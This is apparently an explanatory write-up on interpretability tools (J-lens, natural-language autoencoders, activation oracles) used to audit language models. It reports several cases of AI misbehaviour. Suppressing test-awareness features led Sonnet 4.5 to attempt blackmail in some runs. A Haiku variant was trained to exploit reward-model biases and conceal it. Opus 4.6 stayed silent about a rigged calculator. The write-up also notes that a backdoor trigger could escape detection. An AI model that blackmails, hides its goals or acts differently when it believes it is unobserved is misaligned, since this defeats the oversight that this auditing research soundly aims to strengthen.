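The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that suppressing features related to tests could make the model misbehave. Developers usually find out that a model has recognised a test by reading what it writes, so they would miss a model that recognised one and didn't say so.

In a blackmail scenario, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the prompt. The researchers removed the vectors for these and related words and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most of the other runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. Nanda points out that the removal may simply make the model less likely to write words like "test", which would affect the rest of its reasoning.

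Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response, used the NLA to describe the activations at those tokens, and counted a response as aware if a grading model flagged any of the 50 descriptions. The grading model's labels matched human judgements on 97% of a sample of 186.

Each response has 50 chances to be flagged, so if 1% of descriptions were wrongly flagged, independently of each other, about 39% of responses would count as aware. But only 2 of 50 real coding sessions were flagged, and both were conversations about designing tests. More than 5% of responses were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

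No one can directly check what a model "believes", so the researchers tried to change it and checked whether the measured rate changed too. Steering towards or away from test awareness moved the rate in the expected direction on all six evaluations tested. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

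This is good evidence that the measure tracks something about test awareness, but not that its percentages are accurate. In the blackmail scenario, more responses openly mentioned a test than the NLA flagged, partly because the measure sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Even when a token was next to an open mention of a test, its description often gave no sign of test awareness.

A simple J-lens score, based on the words "fictional" and "simulation", agrees fairly well with the NLA. It ranked a position the NLA had flagged above an unflagged one about 85% of the time. This is reassuring, but both methods depend on how the model relates activations to words, so they could share some errors.

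### Finding a hidden goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model with a secret goal. A variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of the systems that score models in training. It then learned to exploit many of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover why the model behaved strangely.

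Agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing any training data. Typically, an agent got the model to recommend chocolate, read the NLA's descriptions of the response and found a reference to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

The comparison slightly favours the NLA. Neither tool trained on the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the model that had. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, which earlier rules undervalued. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. How much the NLA helped also depended on which training data the agents could search. When they had only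 the first-stage data, which included the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. When they also had later-stage data, they mostly searched that instead, and the NLA raised their success rate.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. One NLA's description of an activation from a passage on Korean history included the claim that the text mentioned a work called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". The passage was about the Joseon dynasty's records but didn't name that work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report false claims about the text "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly constant during training.

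The loss helps explain these errors, because a wrong title from the right dynasty can still lead the reconstructor to roughly the right activation. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction most, deleting a false but related one hurt it less, and deleting an unrelated false one hurt it least. These differences are too noisy on a single description to identify which claims are false.

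They therefore rely on other checks. Claims about the general subject are more often true than names or quotations. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are also more reliable. They can also compare claims about the text with the text. None of these checks directly tests claims about the model's internal processing. Recurrence is also imperfect evidence, because neighbouring activations are similar and could lead to the same mistake.

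The best check on those claims is a different method. In one case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph confirmed this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the original question.

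### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Its training data pairs activations with questions whose answers are known from the original conversation. An oracle is convenient for someone who knows what to ask, but the question can suggest the answer. If asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle could give a plausible yes even if nothing in the activation relates to Russian. An NLA that mentions Russian unprompted provides stronger evidence that the activation represents it.

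Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from their verbalisers. Rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a response on bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up explanation about how memorable a brand name was. They attribute some of these problems to their small, narrow set of training questions. Starting from an NLA worked better than starting from the unmodified model, but first training the model to reproduce the tokens before an activation was simpler, often worked as well and took less compute.

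### Coverage, cost and errors

| Method | Coverage | What a person reads | Cost | How someone could notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Often well over half of the variance, but many rare concepts have no feature | Numbered features with added labels | Expensive to train at large sizes, cheap to use | Measure the reconstruction error and test labels on new texts |
| J-lens | At most about 10% of the variance, mainly concepts with one-token names | A ranked list of words | Cheap to build and use | Swap a word's vector and check the predicted effect |
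| NLA | 60 to 80% of the variance at one layer | A few short paragraphs | Expensive to train and use | Check claims against the text, neighbouring tokens and another method |
| Activation oracle | Whatever the question asks about | An answer | Requires training a model and generating each answer | Reword the question and ask others with known answers |

These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different models and layers, and NLAs ignore the length of the activation. The J-lens seems to select the part of the activation that matters for multi-step reasoning, so its small share is not simply a defect.

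The J-lens takes much less compute than an NLA. Nanda's team built a J-lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight H200 chips, using four prompts. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on the much smaller Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 chip hours, not counting the warm start. Reading an activation with the J-lens takes one matrix multiplication before the unembedding, whereas an NLA generates about 500 tokens. Describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token conversation would therefore take about five million tokens.

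*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares three of the methods by giving each to an auditing agent to judge 18 claims about six transcripts from Opus 4.6. The J-lens roughly matched the NLA on four transcripts but scored lower on the other two. It scored 6.0 out of 10 against the NLA's 9.9 on the reply in Russian, where no words related to Russian appeared in its readout before "vodka", and 4.5 against 10.0 on a case of reward hacking. It did modestly better than a sparse autoencoder in most of the comparisons where they differed. However, the correct answers came from the NLA study, which gave the NLA an advantage, and an error in its original descriptions could have counted as the right answer.

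An omission is harder to notice than a false statement. The reconstruction error of an autoencoder or an NLA shows how much is missing, but not what is missing. The J-lens normally leaves out over 90% of the activation, so a large remainder doesn't indicate a problem. A harmful habit that had become as automatic as breaking lines might never appear in the J-lens readout. NLAs could also miss it if the model holds the relevant information in a form that it can't put into words, as may happen with the trigger for a hidden backdoor.
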